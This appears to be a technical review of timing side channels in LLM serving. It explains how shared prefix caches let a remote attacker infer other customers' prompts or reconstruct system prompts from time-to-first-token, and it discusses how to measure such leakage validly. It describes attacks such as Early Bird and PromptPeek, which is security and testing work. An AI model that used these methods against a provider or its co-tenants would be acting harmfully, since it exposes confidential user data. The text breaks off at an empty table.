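# Evaluating timing side channels in LLM serving: load, context length, predictable prompts and co-tenants

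## How a shared prompt cache leaks through response time

A timing side channel is a leak in which the duration of a computation reveals something about data the observer isn't allowed to see. Servers for large language models (LLMs) have one that comes from reusing earlier work. Many prompts open with the same text, such as an application's instructions or a long document. A server that has already processed that text can cache the result and reuse it for the next request that begins the same way, so the next response starts sooner. If the two requests come from different customers, the second customer can time the response and learn that somebody has sent the text before.

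Operators have good reason to reuse cached prompts. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites savings of up to 90% in cost and 85% in latency on long prompts for Anthropic's Claude models. How much information leaks is harder to determine, because it depends on what else happens to a request between its arrival and its answer.

### From prompt to first token

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It serves a request in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes keys and values, which are arrays of numbers it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores these in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) to avoid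 recomputing them for each new token. This store is called the KV cache.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, processes a request. The engine turns the text into tokens and places the request in a waiting queue. At the start of each processing step, a scheduler selects requests, by default in order of arrival, up to a fixed token budget. The model then makes one forward pass over the whole batch, and the engine assigns the resulting tokens to their requests. A new request spends one or more steps in prefill and receives its first token at the end of the last prefill step. After that, it normally gains one token per step until the answer is complete.

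Time to first token (TTFT) is the interval between sending a request and receiving the first output token. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the latency of a full response as TTFT plus the number of output tokens times the time per token. Reusing a cached opening shortens prefill but does not speed up decoding, so the signal is in the TTFT. An attacker can therefore request a single output token and discard it.

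### How a prefix cache matches text

An ordinary KV cache serves only the request that filled it, whereas a prefix cache keeps the same data after that request ends so that later requests beginning with the same tokens can reuse it. This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of "help me translate this sentence into English", which shares all but its last word with the same request for French. It shares no prefix with "translate this sentence into English", although the two mean the same thing, because their first tokens differ.

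Engines make this comparison in blocks of tokens, 16 to a block by default in vLLM. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the engine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every full block, from the tokens in the block and the hash of the block before it:

h₀ = H(tokens 0–15), h₁ = H(h₀, tokens 16–31), h₂ = H(h₁, tokens 32–47), and so on.

Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so two prompts have matching hashes for a block only if they are identical up to the end of that block. When a request arrives, the engine looks up its hashes in order, reuses the longest unbroken run of cached blocks from the start, and computes the rest. A request is a hit if its opening is in the cache and a miss if the engine has to compute it.

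Only complete blocks are reused. In vLLM's own illustration, which uses four-token blocks, a new prompt matches an earlier one on its first ten tokens but reuses only eight. Where two prompts first differ matters far more than how much they differ overall. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that with 16-token blocks and a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, a prompt that diverges at token 1,990 still matches about 124 blocks, while one that diverges at token 5 matches none.

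SGLang, another open-source engine used in much of this research, keeps its cached prefixes in a radix tree, a branching index of token sequences. In the version that Song and colleagues tested, a match could grow by a single token. This makes unknown text much easier to guess than on a cache with 16-token blocks, where a guess produces no new cache hit until a whole block is right.

Cached blocks stay in memory after their request ends, until the server needs the space for something else. vLLM then discards the least recently used blocks first. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial providers describe retention periods of about five minutes to 24 hours.

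### A worked example

Suppose a victim sends a prompt that opens with a confidential document of 2,119 tokens. An attacker has a copy of the document and wants to know whether anyone is using it. A little later, the attacker sends two requests to the same server, each asking for one token of output. One request opens with the document and the other with unrelated text of the same length. The lengths must match because a longer prompt takes longer to process whether or not any of it is cached.

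The engine finds no matching block for the unrelated text, so it computes all 2,119 tokens. For the document, it finds 132 full blocks covering 2,112 tokens, so it computes only the remaining seven. Addagada timed both cases on an otherwise ordinary setup, a model of about seven billion parameters running under vLLM on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive with the uncached opening and 32.8 milliseconds with the cached one.

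A rough calculation by Song and colleagues explains a gap of that size. Computing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter. For a seven-billion-parameter model on a fully utilised A100, that means 14 billion operations at 312 trillion per second, or 0.045 milliseconds. Loading a token's stored keys and values from GPU memory takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth as long. For 2,119 tokens, the estimate is about 95 milliseconds of computation and less than one millisecond of loading. Addagada measured a gap of 117 milliseconds, and a GPU running somewhat below full utilisation would account for a difference of that order.

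The example in two ways makes the attack look easier than it is. Addagada read the times from the engine's own counters, which exclude network delay, while a real attacker times both responses over a connection whose delay varies. A real attacker also gets only one clean measurement of each text, because the first probe (a request sent to learn whether a text is cached) puts the text into the cache. Until the server evicts those blocks, a second probe will hit the cache regardless of what the victim did.

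### Why other people's requests matter

The example also assumes that nobody else is using the server. Under load, engines use continuous batching. After every step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones may join, so no request has to wait for a whole batch to finish. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the engine schedules requests that are already decoding first, then fills the rest of the token budget with prompts waiting for prefill. If a prompt does not fit, the engine splits it and continues it in the next step. All the work in a step starts and finishes together, so a short request that shares a step with a long one has to wait for the long one.

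Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, split the resulting delay into parts:

TTFT = gateway time + queueing time + execution time.

Gateway time includes network travel time. Queueing time is the remainder of the step in progress when the request arrives, plus the full length of every step that runs before the scheduler selects the request. Execution time is the total length of the steps from that selection to the first token. A cache hit directly affects only execution time. With a budget of 2,048 tokens per step, vLLM's default on one common type of GPU, the document above needs at least two steps if it is uncached but can be processed in one if it is cached.

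The queueing part of the response time depends on other customers' requests. Suppose the attacker's probe for the document arrives just behind another customer's uncached prompt of the same length. On Addagada's figures, the probe waits roughly 150 milliseconds before its own 33 milliseconds of processing begin, so a hit comes back later than a miss would on an idle machine. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the other customer's prompt delays the comparison request instead, an uncached document looks fast beside it and the attacker wrongly records a hit.

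Queueing can expose the leak as well as hide it. A cache hit removes work from the queue, so the requests waiting behind it also finish earlier. One customer's cache hit can therefore be visible in the response times of requests that didn't use the cached text.

### What the attacker needs and what a hit gives away

The attacker in this literature is weak. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) assumes a remote customer who can submit requests and time the responses but has no measurements from inside the server, its GPU or its scheduler. Wu and colleagues also limit the attacker to an ordinary user's access, plus knowledge of the engine's default behaviour and of the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), both of which are usually public. Song and colleagues add a preparatory phase in which the attacker studies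 how different inputs affect the system's timing. None of these attackers can read other users' responses or send requests in their name.

An attacker who has an account, can time responses and can guess at prompts still needs to share a cache with the victim. Several commercial providers now limit sharing to a single organisation, workspace or account, so the attacker would have to be inside the same boundary as the victim. Timing may also be unnecessary. Some services report the number of cached tokens in their usage data or charge less for those tokens, and either can reveal a cache hit directly. Someone who tests only response times would miss these leaks.

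An attacker learns from a hit only that some recent request began with exactly the guessed text, at least as far as the last matching block. The timing does not reveal which account sent the request, why it was sent, or what text followed. But if the guessed text contains a patient's name, a hit shows that somebody has been processing text about that patient, though not who. Sun and Xiao point out in *Isonomy* that even hits on a published system prompt, the standing instructions an application places before every conversation, would let an outsider estimate how widely people use the application and at what times.

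A cache miss is much weaker evidence than a hit. Nobody may have sent the text, but a miss could also occur after somebody sent it, if the server has since evicted it or the probe reached a different instance (another copy of the model with its own cache).

A membership test checks whether a given text is cached. This is easier than recovering text the attacker does not know, which takes many such tests in a row while the victim's blocks stay in the cache. Sun and Xiao nonetheless treat membership as the basic question in *Where the Savings Go*. They prove that if the server consults content only through cache lookups, a bound on what one membership test reveals also bounds how well an attacker can tell apart candidate texts of equal length. A service that passes a demanding membership test has therefore limited both kinds of leak.

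### The first reports

Several groups found the leak at almost the same time. Song and colleagues notified engine developers and commercial providers in September 2024, and the SGLang team told them that another group had reported the issue within the same week. Their attack, called Early Bird, rebuilt system prompts on SGLang token by token. A language model proposed the next token, the attacker timed a request containing it against a request known to miss the cache, and a fast enough response confirmed the guess. Their paper also covered semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. These also leak through timing, but they match by similarity and skip the model entirely, so measurements of one kind of cache do not apply to the other.

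InputSnatch followed in November 2024. vLLM caches prompts in 16-token blocks, and guessing a whole block is difficult, so Zheng and colleagues attacked applications whose prompts follow a known template with only a few variable fields. They also found a visible gap in response time between cache hits and misses on OpenAI's commercial interface, despite network and scheduling noise.

The third attack, PromptPeek, appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2025 and relied on the order of responses rather than on measured time differences. SGLang could be set to prioritize waiting requests by how much of their text was already cached. Wu and colleagues surrounded their guesses with dummy requests and watched the order in which the answers came back, since a correct guess would be answered before the wrong ones. Later papers tend to group PromptPeek with the other two attacks; Addagada,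 for instance, describes it as a comparison of TTFT patterns, which does not match the original. The distinction matters when testing a server, because a result that depends on one scheduling policy is weak evidence about an engine that serves requests in order of arrival.

vLLM received a formal security advisory in May 2025. According to GitHub's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, a matching opening of eight tokens was enough to separate hits from misses almost perfectly, while with a single token the separation was barely better than chance. CVE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) rates the severity as low, 2.6 out of 10, and lists the problem as patched in version 0.9.0. "Patched" is a generous word here. Addagada measured the gap of 117 milliseconds on version 0.26.0. vLLM does offer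 protection in the form of a salt, a value mixed into the first block's hash so that only requests carrying the same value can share blocks, but the salt is optional, and requests sent without one can still share.

The advisory's figures came from a 70-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, with blocks of two tokens instead of the default 16. It is far from clear that they apply to any production service, and the same is true of most figures in this field. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the gap between hits and misses varied with the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and the load, and that it nearly disappeared at high request rates. Abu Bakar warns that measurements on a quiet system can overstate how reliable an attack would be on a shared one. Sun and Xiao, however, replayed recorded production traffic on a server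 at up to half its capacity and could still tell whether a text was cached, with very few errors, from one probe and the attacker's own requests queued around it. All three results can be right, because they come from different servers under different loads, and Sun and Xiao used a different signal.

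## How leakage is measured and what makes a measurement valid

The conflicting results at the end of the last section are also reported in different units. Pennas and colleagues plotted how far the response times of hits and misses overlap, Abu Bakar computed effect sizes and ranking scores, and Sun and Xiao counted how often a single guess was right. Under a simple model of the noise, any of these units can be converted into the others. But conversion can't correct an experiment in which the supposed misses were actually hits, which is an easy mistake to make.

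### Two worlds and one probe

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao define leakage by comparing two worlds. In the hit world, the victim sends the secret text. In the miss world, the victim sends a different text of the same length that nobody else uses. Everything else stays the same, and the attacker probes for the secret in both worlds. For each trial, the experimenter picks a world at random, generates fresh text and records what the attacker observes. Because the worlds differ only in what the cache holds, any systematic difference between their recordings must come from the cache.

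In the miss trials, the victim sends a substitute request so that miss probes, like hit probes, always follow recent work. Without it, miss probes would often follow an idle spell instead, and recent work by itself changes a server's speed. In one of Sun and Xiao's microbenchmarks, an Nvidia L40S GPU ran the five steps after an idle spell about 45 milliseconds faster. On the same type of GPU, a cache hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds. Without the substitute request, an effect of idling could therefore be mistaken for a good part of the time saved by a cache hit, or could offset that saving.

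### From response times to a number

The trials produce two sets of response times, one for cache hits and one for misses. An attacker who has to decide from a single response can choose a time threshold and answer "cached" if the response arrives sooner. The true positive rate is the share of hits labeled "cached", and the false positive rate is the share of misses labeled "cached". Raising the threshold increases both rates.

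One-shot advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate when the attacker gets one probe per secret. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. If hits and misses are equally likely, the attacker guesses right with probability (1 + advantage)/2, so an advantage of 0.3 means being right 65% of the time. Abu Bakar reports the two rates at the Youden threshold, where their difference is largest.

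Overlap describes the same thing from the other side. Write f(t) for the density of hit times and g(t) for the density of miss times. Pennas and colleagues compute

overlap = ∫ min(f(t), g(t)) dt,

which is 1 when the two distributions coincide and 0 when they are completely separate. The best advantage that any decision rule can reach, with a threshold or without, is exactly 1 minus the overlap. (Statisticians know this quantity as the total variation distance.) The weakness of the measure is that f and g are unknown. Pennas and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth bump on each measured time and adds up the bumps. Wide bumps blur a real gap and narrow ones can turn chance into a gap. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing conditions measured in the same way than as a limit on what an attacker can learn.

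AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen miss is slower than a randomly chosen hit, so 0.5 is chance. To compute it, rank all the times together from slowest to fastest and add up the ranks of the hits. With R for that sum, h for the number of hits and m for the number of misses,

AUROC = (R − h(h + 1)/2) / (h × m).

Only the order of the response times matters, so a response that takes ten seconds because of a one-off delay counts no more than one that is slightly slower than the rest.

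Cohen's d, by contrast, is about averages:

d = (mean miss time − mean hit time) / pooled standard deviation.

The effect size d is the average gap between hit and miss times relative to the scatter of the individual times. When hits are slower than misses, d is negative. Abu Bakar keeps negative values instead of rounding them up to zero because they show how unstable the signal is.

Suppose hit and miss times both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The difference between one random miss and one random hit has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single time, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best threshold is halfway between the two means, d/2 standard deviations from each, so the best one-shot advantage is 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

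| Cohen's d | AUROC | Best one-shot advantage | Overlap | Single guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 54% |
| 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 65% |
| 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 84% |
| 4.65 | 0.9995 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 99% |

The d values of 0.78 and 0.21 are means that Abu Bakar measured on one server, without and with added background traffic. A d of 0.8 is a large effect by statistical convention, but here the attacker is still wrong about one time in three. A normally distributed signal would need a d of about 4.65 to match the advantage of 0.98 that Sun and Xiao reached.

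Real response times have a long tail of slow responses rather than a normal distribution, so the conversion from d to AUROC can be well off. In another of Abu Bakar's experiments, the mean d without added traffic was about 0.30, for which the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.58. The measured AUROC was 0.650, which corresponds to a d of 0.54. This is probably because a few very slow responses inflate the standard deviation, which lowers d but hardly changes the ranks that determine AUROC. The two figures also summarise the data differently, since d is averaged over 15 runs and the AUROC pools all their trials.

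A single score can also hide differences in how services leak. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 17 commercial providers' APIs in the autumn of 2024. It lists the response times of 25 identical requests sent in a row to an OpenAI embedding model. Six responses took between 32 and 39 milliseconds, and all the others took at least 76. Cache hits on that service were unmistakable but infrequent, probably because a router spread the requests over servers with separate caches. The trials meant to produce hits therefore contained many misses, which made the overall score mediocre. A service on which every hit occurs but noise blurs all of them could get the same score. The attacker's position is quite different in the two cases, because a fast response from the OpenAI service was nearly conclusive evidence of a hit.

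Gu and colleagues measure some of this with average precision. Precision is the share of "cached" guesses that are correct, and they average it over thresholds from the strictest, which finds almost no hits, to the loosest, which finds them all. When hits and misses are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5. Most of the services where they detected caching scored around 0.8, with nearly perfect precision at strict thresholds.

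### A tiny p-value is not a reliable guess

Gu and colleagues used the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to decide whether a provider cached prompts at all. They collected 250 response times from a procedure designed to produce cache hits and 250 from one designed to produce misses. The test statistic, D, is the largest amount, over all times t, by which the share of the first set faster than t exceeds the share of the second set faster than t.

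D is also the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at the best threshold for those samples. In other words, the statistic is itself an estimate of one-shot advantage. The p-value is something else: the probability that two samples from one and the same distribution would differ by at least D. For two samples of n times each, the one-sided p-value is roughly

p ≈ exp(−nD²).

The sample size is in the exponent of the p-value formula, so collecting more samples can sharply lower the p-value even when the leak is no larger. For a weak leak with D = 0.1, where the attacker guesses right 55% of the time, 250 samples per procedure give a p-value of about 0.08, which is weak evidence. With 2,500 samples per procedure and the same D, the p-value is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The larger sample makes the experimenter almost certain that the leak exists, but it doesn't make the attacker's guesses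 more accurate.

Published results show the same gap between statistical significance and the accuracy of a guess. For prompts shared between unrelated customers of the provider Fireworks, timed at the client, Gu and colleagues report a p-value of 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ and an average precision of 0.77. Inverting the test gives D = 0.38, so the best threshold on those data would be right about 69% of the time. The gap is wider in *Isonomy*, where Sun and Xiao ran 1,800 trials on OpenAI's API, comparing the response times of their own requests with a fresh prompt of about 16,000 tokens and with one of 64 tokens. The longer prompt delayed the first token by 40 milliseconds at the median (95% confidence interval 27.5 to 53.0), so the effect is almost certainly real. But the advantage from a single response was only 0.115, which means a guess would be right about 56% of the time.

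A significance test can also miss a leak that is useful to an attacker. Gu and colleagues set their significance level at 10⁻⁸ to keep false alarms rare across many tests. With 250 samples per procedure, a leak must produce a D of about 0.27 to reach that level. A service with a true advantage of 0.2 would usually pass this audit, although an attacker checking a list of a thousand names might find that advantage useful. The test is well suited to detecting shared caches, where a false accusation is a serious error and the auditor can collect as many samples as the budget allows, but passing it is weak evidence that a server is safe.

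Choosing the best threshold and scoring it on the same data also overstates the attacker's success. With no leak and 250 samples per procedure, the formula above gives a D above 0.05 in half of experiments and above 0.11 in one in 20. With 50 samples, D exceeds 0.24 in one experiment in 20. Sun and Xiao therefore choose the threshold on half of the probes and score it on the other half. They also simulate the upper confidence bound that pure noise would produce at each sample size. Its 95th percentile, which they call the noise bound, is 0.088 with 1,000 probes per case and 0.029 with 9,000. They treat a result below the noise bound only as evidence that this particular probe found no leak.

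With enough tests, some results will exceed the noise bound by chance. When Sun and Xiao tested their own defence on 62 overlapping subsets of the data, three upper bounds exceeded the noise bound, and about three would be expected to do so by chance. Reporting only those three would have misleadingly suggested a leak.

### Averaging, and why the attacker rarely can

An attacker can reduce noise by averaging several readings. The mean of n independent readings has a standard deviation √n times smaller, while the gap between hits and misses stays the same, so d grows by a factor of √n. To reach d = 2, where a guess is right 84% of the time, the attacker needs (2/d)² readings, which is about 7 for Abu Bakar's d of 0.78 and about 90 for a d of 0.21.

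Abu Bakar makes a similar calculation for majority voting. Each pair of probes, one uncached and one cached, counts as one vote for whichever response was faster. Without added traffic, a single pair came out in the right order with probability 0.695, so a majority of nine pairs would be right with probability 0.895. In the worst condition in the experiment, the probability for a single pair was 0.525, and a majority of nine would be right with probability only 0.562.

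Both calculations require independent readings, but the first probe caches the text, so an attacker gets only one clean reading of each text until the server evicts it. Sun and Xiao found in *Isonomy* that sending the probes almost simultaneously does not solve this. Abu Bakar's pairs avoid the problem only because the experimenter knows the right answer and can start each pair with fresh text, which an attacker testing one particular secret cannot do.

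The attacker can wait for eviction between readings, but with a wait of five minutes, the shortest retention period that commercial providers describe, 90 readings would take seven and a half hours. The victim would also have to send the text again before each reading.

Splitting the secret does not help much either. Suppose an attacker probes the first quarter of a long document, then the first half, then three quarters, then all of it. Each probe tests a new stretch of text, so the attacker gets four separate readings, but each reading has only a quarter of the time difference and the noise of a full response. Adding the readings restores the whole difference but doubles the standard deviation, so d is half what a single probe of the whole document would give.

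An experimenter who controls the server can clear the cache between measurements. Gu and colleagues raise this against the Early Bird attack of Song and colleagues, whose simulated version relied on explicit clearing and took over 200 measurements on average for each recovered token. They consider such attacks unlikely to be a practical threat for now. Their objection is fair for the reconstruction of unknown prompts, which takes a long series of correct answers, but weaker for a membership test, where one good reading is enough. An attacker can also get several readings from one probe by timing other requests queued behind it, and Sun and Xiao's high figures depend on these extra readings.

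Running many trials in an experiment is different from averaging several readings to produce one answer. Abu Bakar pools 750 trials in one condition, each with its own answer, which makes the AUROC estimate more precise but does not make any single answer more reliable. A report that gives accuracy after averaging should therefore state how many independent readings went into each answer and how an attacker would obtain them.

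### What a positive answer is worth

Advantage and AUROC do not account for how likely the text was to be in the cache to begin with. In a laboratory experiment, half of the trials are hits. An attacker who tries a list of names or account numbers expects nearly all of them to miss, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

Sun and Xiao calculate how often a positive answer is right in their attack on a server running at up to half its capacity. The attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 hit trials and in 1 of 782 miss trials. One error is too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, but the rate is below 0.61% with 95% confidence. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 candidates and 100 of them are cached. Nearly all of the 100 give a positive answer, and at the 0.61% limit so do about 60 of the 9,900 that are not cached. A positive answer is then right about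 62% of the time. If only one candidate in 1,000 is cached, there are 10 true positives and 61 false ones, and a positive answer is right 14% of the time.

In general, with a share q of candidates cached,

P(cached | positive) = q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Since 0.61% is an upper bound, the percentages are the least favourable to the attacker that the data allow. At the rate actually observed, 1 in 782, a positive would be right almost 90% of the time when one candidate in 100 is cached. An experiment with fewer than a thousand misses cannot distinguish these two situations, even though an operator would probably respond to them differently.

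The same attack did worse behind a proxy that handles encryption, a common setup for production servers. Its false positive rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%, and Sun and Xiao have not isolated the reasons. The advantage was still at least 0.88. But if one candidate in 100 were cached, fewer than 30% of positives would be correct, even if the attacker detected every hit.

Weaker signals perform much worse. In the normal model, d = 0.78, an effect size that many fields would call large, gives an AUROC of 0.71. With the threshold halfway between the means, the true positive rate is 65% and the false positive rate is 35%. If one candidate in 100 is cached, a positive answer raises a candidate's probability of being cached from 1% to 1.8%. A threshold strict enough to cut the false positive rate to 0.61% would find only 4% of the hits, and about 6.5% of its positives would be correct.

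None of this protects a victim if the attacker already has a good idea of what they are working on. If an attacker is trying to tell which of two plausible documents a company is using, the prior is one half and a moderate advantage is useful. A test report should therefore give both error rates, with their intervals and the threshold, so that readers can apply the prior for their own service.

### When the cold arm is warm

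Experimenters often call miss trials the cold arm of the test and hit trials the warm or cached arm. Addagada points out that if the server has already cached the text used in the cold arm, both arms are fast and the test appears to show no leak. This mistake can't be detected from the response times alone.

Prompts meant to miss the cache can easily hit it. A script that reuses its prompts, even from the previous day's run, will get cache hits if the retention period is long enough. A script that puts the same instructions before the random text will get hits on the instructions in both arms. In a test with several candidates, the probes themselves also fill the cache. Sun and Xiao had an attacker guess which of four passages a victim had retrieved. Between 1.9% and 2.8% of the probes marked one of the three wrong passages as cached, in part because earlier probes had put it there.

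If a share c of the cold arm consists of full cache hits, the measured advantage shrinks to 1 − c times its true value. Addagada's times of 32.8 milliseconds cached and 149.6 uncached give a ratio of 0.22, and Addagada counts anything below 0.40 as a breach. If about 60% of the cold requests had hit the cache, the cold average would have dropped to about 80 milliseconds and the ratio would have risen to 0.41, so the server would have passed.

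Addagada accepted a run only if it passed five checks fixed in advance, and describes three of them. The most important required the prefix-cache hit rate in the cold arm, as counted by the server, to stay below 5%. It was 0.7%. Every cold request began with unique text to keep the rate low, because unique text at the end of the prompt would not have prevented cache hits.

Another check compares the cold arm's timing with the GPU's peak speed. At two operations per parameter for each token, a fully uncached request of 2,119 tokens to a model with 7.6 billion parameters takes at least about 103 milliseconds on an A100. Addagada's measured time corresponds to 69.0% of peak speed. The check is coarse, because on these figures around 40% of the text would have to be cached before the average time fell below the limit. But it requires only the model's size and the type of GPU, not access to the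 server, and it would have detected the 60% case above.

The last of the three gates required two separate blocks of runs, each with 50 requests per arm, to agree. They differed by 1.14%. Such agreement rules out a fluke or a drifting server, but the counter is still needed because a script could contaminate both blocks in the same way.

The warm arm also needs checking, since eviction or routing to another server can turn a trial labelled as a hit into a miss. Abu Bakar confirmed that caching was active from the server's running totals, which showed hits on 568,208 of 1,393,313 tokens. These totals mix the probes with everyone else's requests, so one cannot tell from them whether a given probe hit. A count for each request is much better. The llama.cpp engine provides one, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of whether caching changes a model's output, uses it to measure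 cache exposure for every response. Some commercial services return a similar count with their usage data.

An experimenter can use such a count to tell whether the text was no longer in the cache or was still there but noise hid the timing difference. Timing alone can't distinguish these two failures, and only the second means the timing was too noisy to read.

### Text, order and controls

The simplest way to guarantee a cache miss is to send random text. Gu and colleagues built prompts of 5,000 single letters separated by spaces. Common tokenizers turn each letter into one token, so all the prompts have the same length, and the probability that two of them share their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵. To produce hits that resemble actual use, they sent probes that repeated the first 95% of the victim's prompt and then diverged. Mixture-of-experts models send different tokens through different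 parts of the network, so their processing time can depend on the content, as Sun and Xiao observed. For these models, the comparison text should be of the same kind as the secret, because comparing English prose with random letters could produce a timing gap unrelated to the cache.

Servers also change speed over the day. If all the misses run in the morning and all the hits in the afternoon, the effect of caching can't be separated from the effect of the time of day. Gu and colleagues randomised the order of their measurements. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) adapted their audit and interleaved misses and hits. Each of its 250 rounds timed a miss, had a simulated victim fill the cache and then timed a hit, with half a second between requests, so slow drift affects misses and hits about equally.

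The order within a round was fixed, however, so the hit always came just after another long request. Abu Bakar's work has a similar weakness. One experiment ran its load conditions in consecutive blocks over about two and a half hours. When a follow-up interleaved three of them, the effect size in the most heavily loaded condition fell from 0.14 to 0.07, although the ranking of the conditions did not change. Abu Bakar acknowledges that the follow-up ran the conditions in the same sequence every round, so position could still have affected the results. A random draw for each trial, as in the two-world design, removes both problems with little extra work.

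A positive control shows whether a test can detect a leak. For cache sharing between accounts, the obvious control is to run the same procedure within one account, where the provider openly reuses prompts. Fahey did this with three providers, and the control failed on OpenAI. The usage data reported cached tokens, so hits were occurring, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the response times gave p = 0.13. The timing test between different accounts gave p = 0.69, which is not evidence of isolation because the same test had missed the hits within one account. The evidence of isolation came from the token counts, which showed no hits between accounts. Gu and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with DeepSeek, where the token counts confirmed hits but the response times showed no significant difference.

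When Fahey tested the provider Groq within one account, the result was highly significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹), but hits were slower on average than misses, at 0.766 seconds against 0.460. Between accounts, the probes meant to hit were 0.14 seconds faster on average, although the usage data showed no sharing. Average times over a public network can evidently be off by more than a cache hit saves. The slower hits are also a reason to report the direction of a difference along with its p-value, or to use a one-sided test, as Gu and colleagues did.

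Tests of defences need positive controls even more, because their designers hope to see a low number. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao found that cache hits on 2,048 tokens were undetectable on their busy cluster even without a defence. A defence tested there only on hits of that length would have looked perfect even if it had no effect.

The complementary check is to compare a condition with itself. *Same Request, Different Answer* runs each arm twice, and a difference between two runs with the cache disabled would point to an uncontrolled source of variation. A timing study can do the same by comparing two sets of misses collected under different labels. Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison by accident. Their procedure sends between one and 25 victim requests before each hit probe and none before a miss, an imbalance that the two-world design avoids. But when they ran the same procedure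 between separate organisations on Anthropic's API, which does not share its cache across organisations, the p-values ranged from 0.24 to 0.87. On that service, at least, the extra requests did not create a false signal.

### Whose clock

An experimenter can measure response time at the client or on the server, and the choice affects what the result means. Addagada's figures come from the engine's own counters and establish that the engine leaks. Only timing at the client can show whether a remote user could detect the leak.

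Gu and colleagues used both clocks where they could, since more than half of the APIs they tested disclosed a processing time in the response, often in an undocumented header. On the Fireworks test mentioned earlier, the p-value was 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ by the client's clock and 5.2 × 10⁻³² by the server's. These correspond to advantages of 0.38 and 0.52 at the best threshold, so the network between California and the server reduced the attacker's signal by about a quarter. However, an attacker could also have used the server's clock, because the provider sent its time with each response.

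Many studies, including Abu Bakar's, time a complete response limited to one output token. This is close to TTFT but also includes the time spent handling the request and delivering the response. The difference hardly affects comparisons between conditions within one experiment, but it can matter a good deal when comparing gaps in milliseconds across papers.

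## Context length, model size and hardware

Differences in milliseconds between cache hits and misses are hard to compare across two papers, even when both used the same clock, because the time a hit saves depends mainly on the number of cached tokens, the size of the model and the speed of the GPU. A tester can use these factors to estimate the difference before sending any requests and judge whether a planned test could detect it.

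### Estimating the gap

At two operations per parameter for each token, prefill over n tokens takes about 2 × P × n operations for a model with P parameters. The GPU performs them at an effective speed S, which is its peak speed times the share of that peak it reaches in practice. The gap between a miss and a hit is then roughly

gap ≈ 2 × P × n / S − F,

where n is the number of cached tokens and F is the time a hit still takes. Loading the cached keys and values is a small part of F as long as they are in GPU memory. A larger part is the minimum duration of a forward pass. However few tokens a pass contains, the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory, which takes about 10 milliseconds for a model of this class on an A100, and the engine needs time to launch the work.

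Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds for a miss on 2,119 tokens with a model of 7.6 billion parameters, and derived the effective speed, 69% of the A100's peak, from that figure. The same figure therefore cannot test the estimate, but a second run, with a shared opening of 1,447 tokens, can. At the same effective speed, a miss in that run should take 102 milliseconds, and the measured time was 104.1.

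Hits took 32.8 milliseconds with the longer opening and 38.7 with the shorter one. Shortening the opening by 32% reduced the gap by 44%, from 117 milliseconds to 65, because F does not shrink with the text. Each uncached token takes about 0.07 milliseconds on this server, so if F stays near 35 milliseconds, the gap should disappear at around 500 tokens. This estimate extrapolates from two points, but it suggests why a test with a short prompt might not detect a gap.

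In *PrefixBench-H100*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran a model of the same size on an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100 data-centre GPU. They sent requests one at a time, with prefix caching on or off, and timed them at the client. Judging by their reported hit rates, each prompt had about 500 tokens of new text after the shared opening. With 2,048 shared tokens, caching cut the median TTFT from 92.1 to 37.2 milliseconds. That gap of 55 milliseconds is less than half the one Addagada measured on the A100 at almost the same length. With 8,192 shared tokens, the gap grew to 292 milliseconds.

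In the same study, Shewale and colleagues served a 32-billion-parameter model. When they gave it far more distinct openings than its cache could hold, nearly every request missed, and the median TTFT was 1.42 seconds. This is close to the 1.45 seconds obtained by scaling the smaller model's 345 milliseconds in proportion to the number of parameters. When the openings fit in the cache, the median was 0.09 seconds.

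Slow hardware has the opposite effect to the H100, so a small model on a slow machine can leak more clearly than a larger one in a data centre. Addagada repeated the measurement with llama.cpp on an Apple M4, a laptop-class chip, using a three-billion-parameter model and an opening of 781 tokens. A miss took 1,861 milliseconds and a hit took 173. By the same formula, the effective speed was about 2.5 trillion operations per second, compared with 215 trillion on the A100.

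| Model and hardware | Shared tokens | Miss (ms) | Hit (ms) | Gap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
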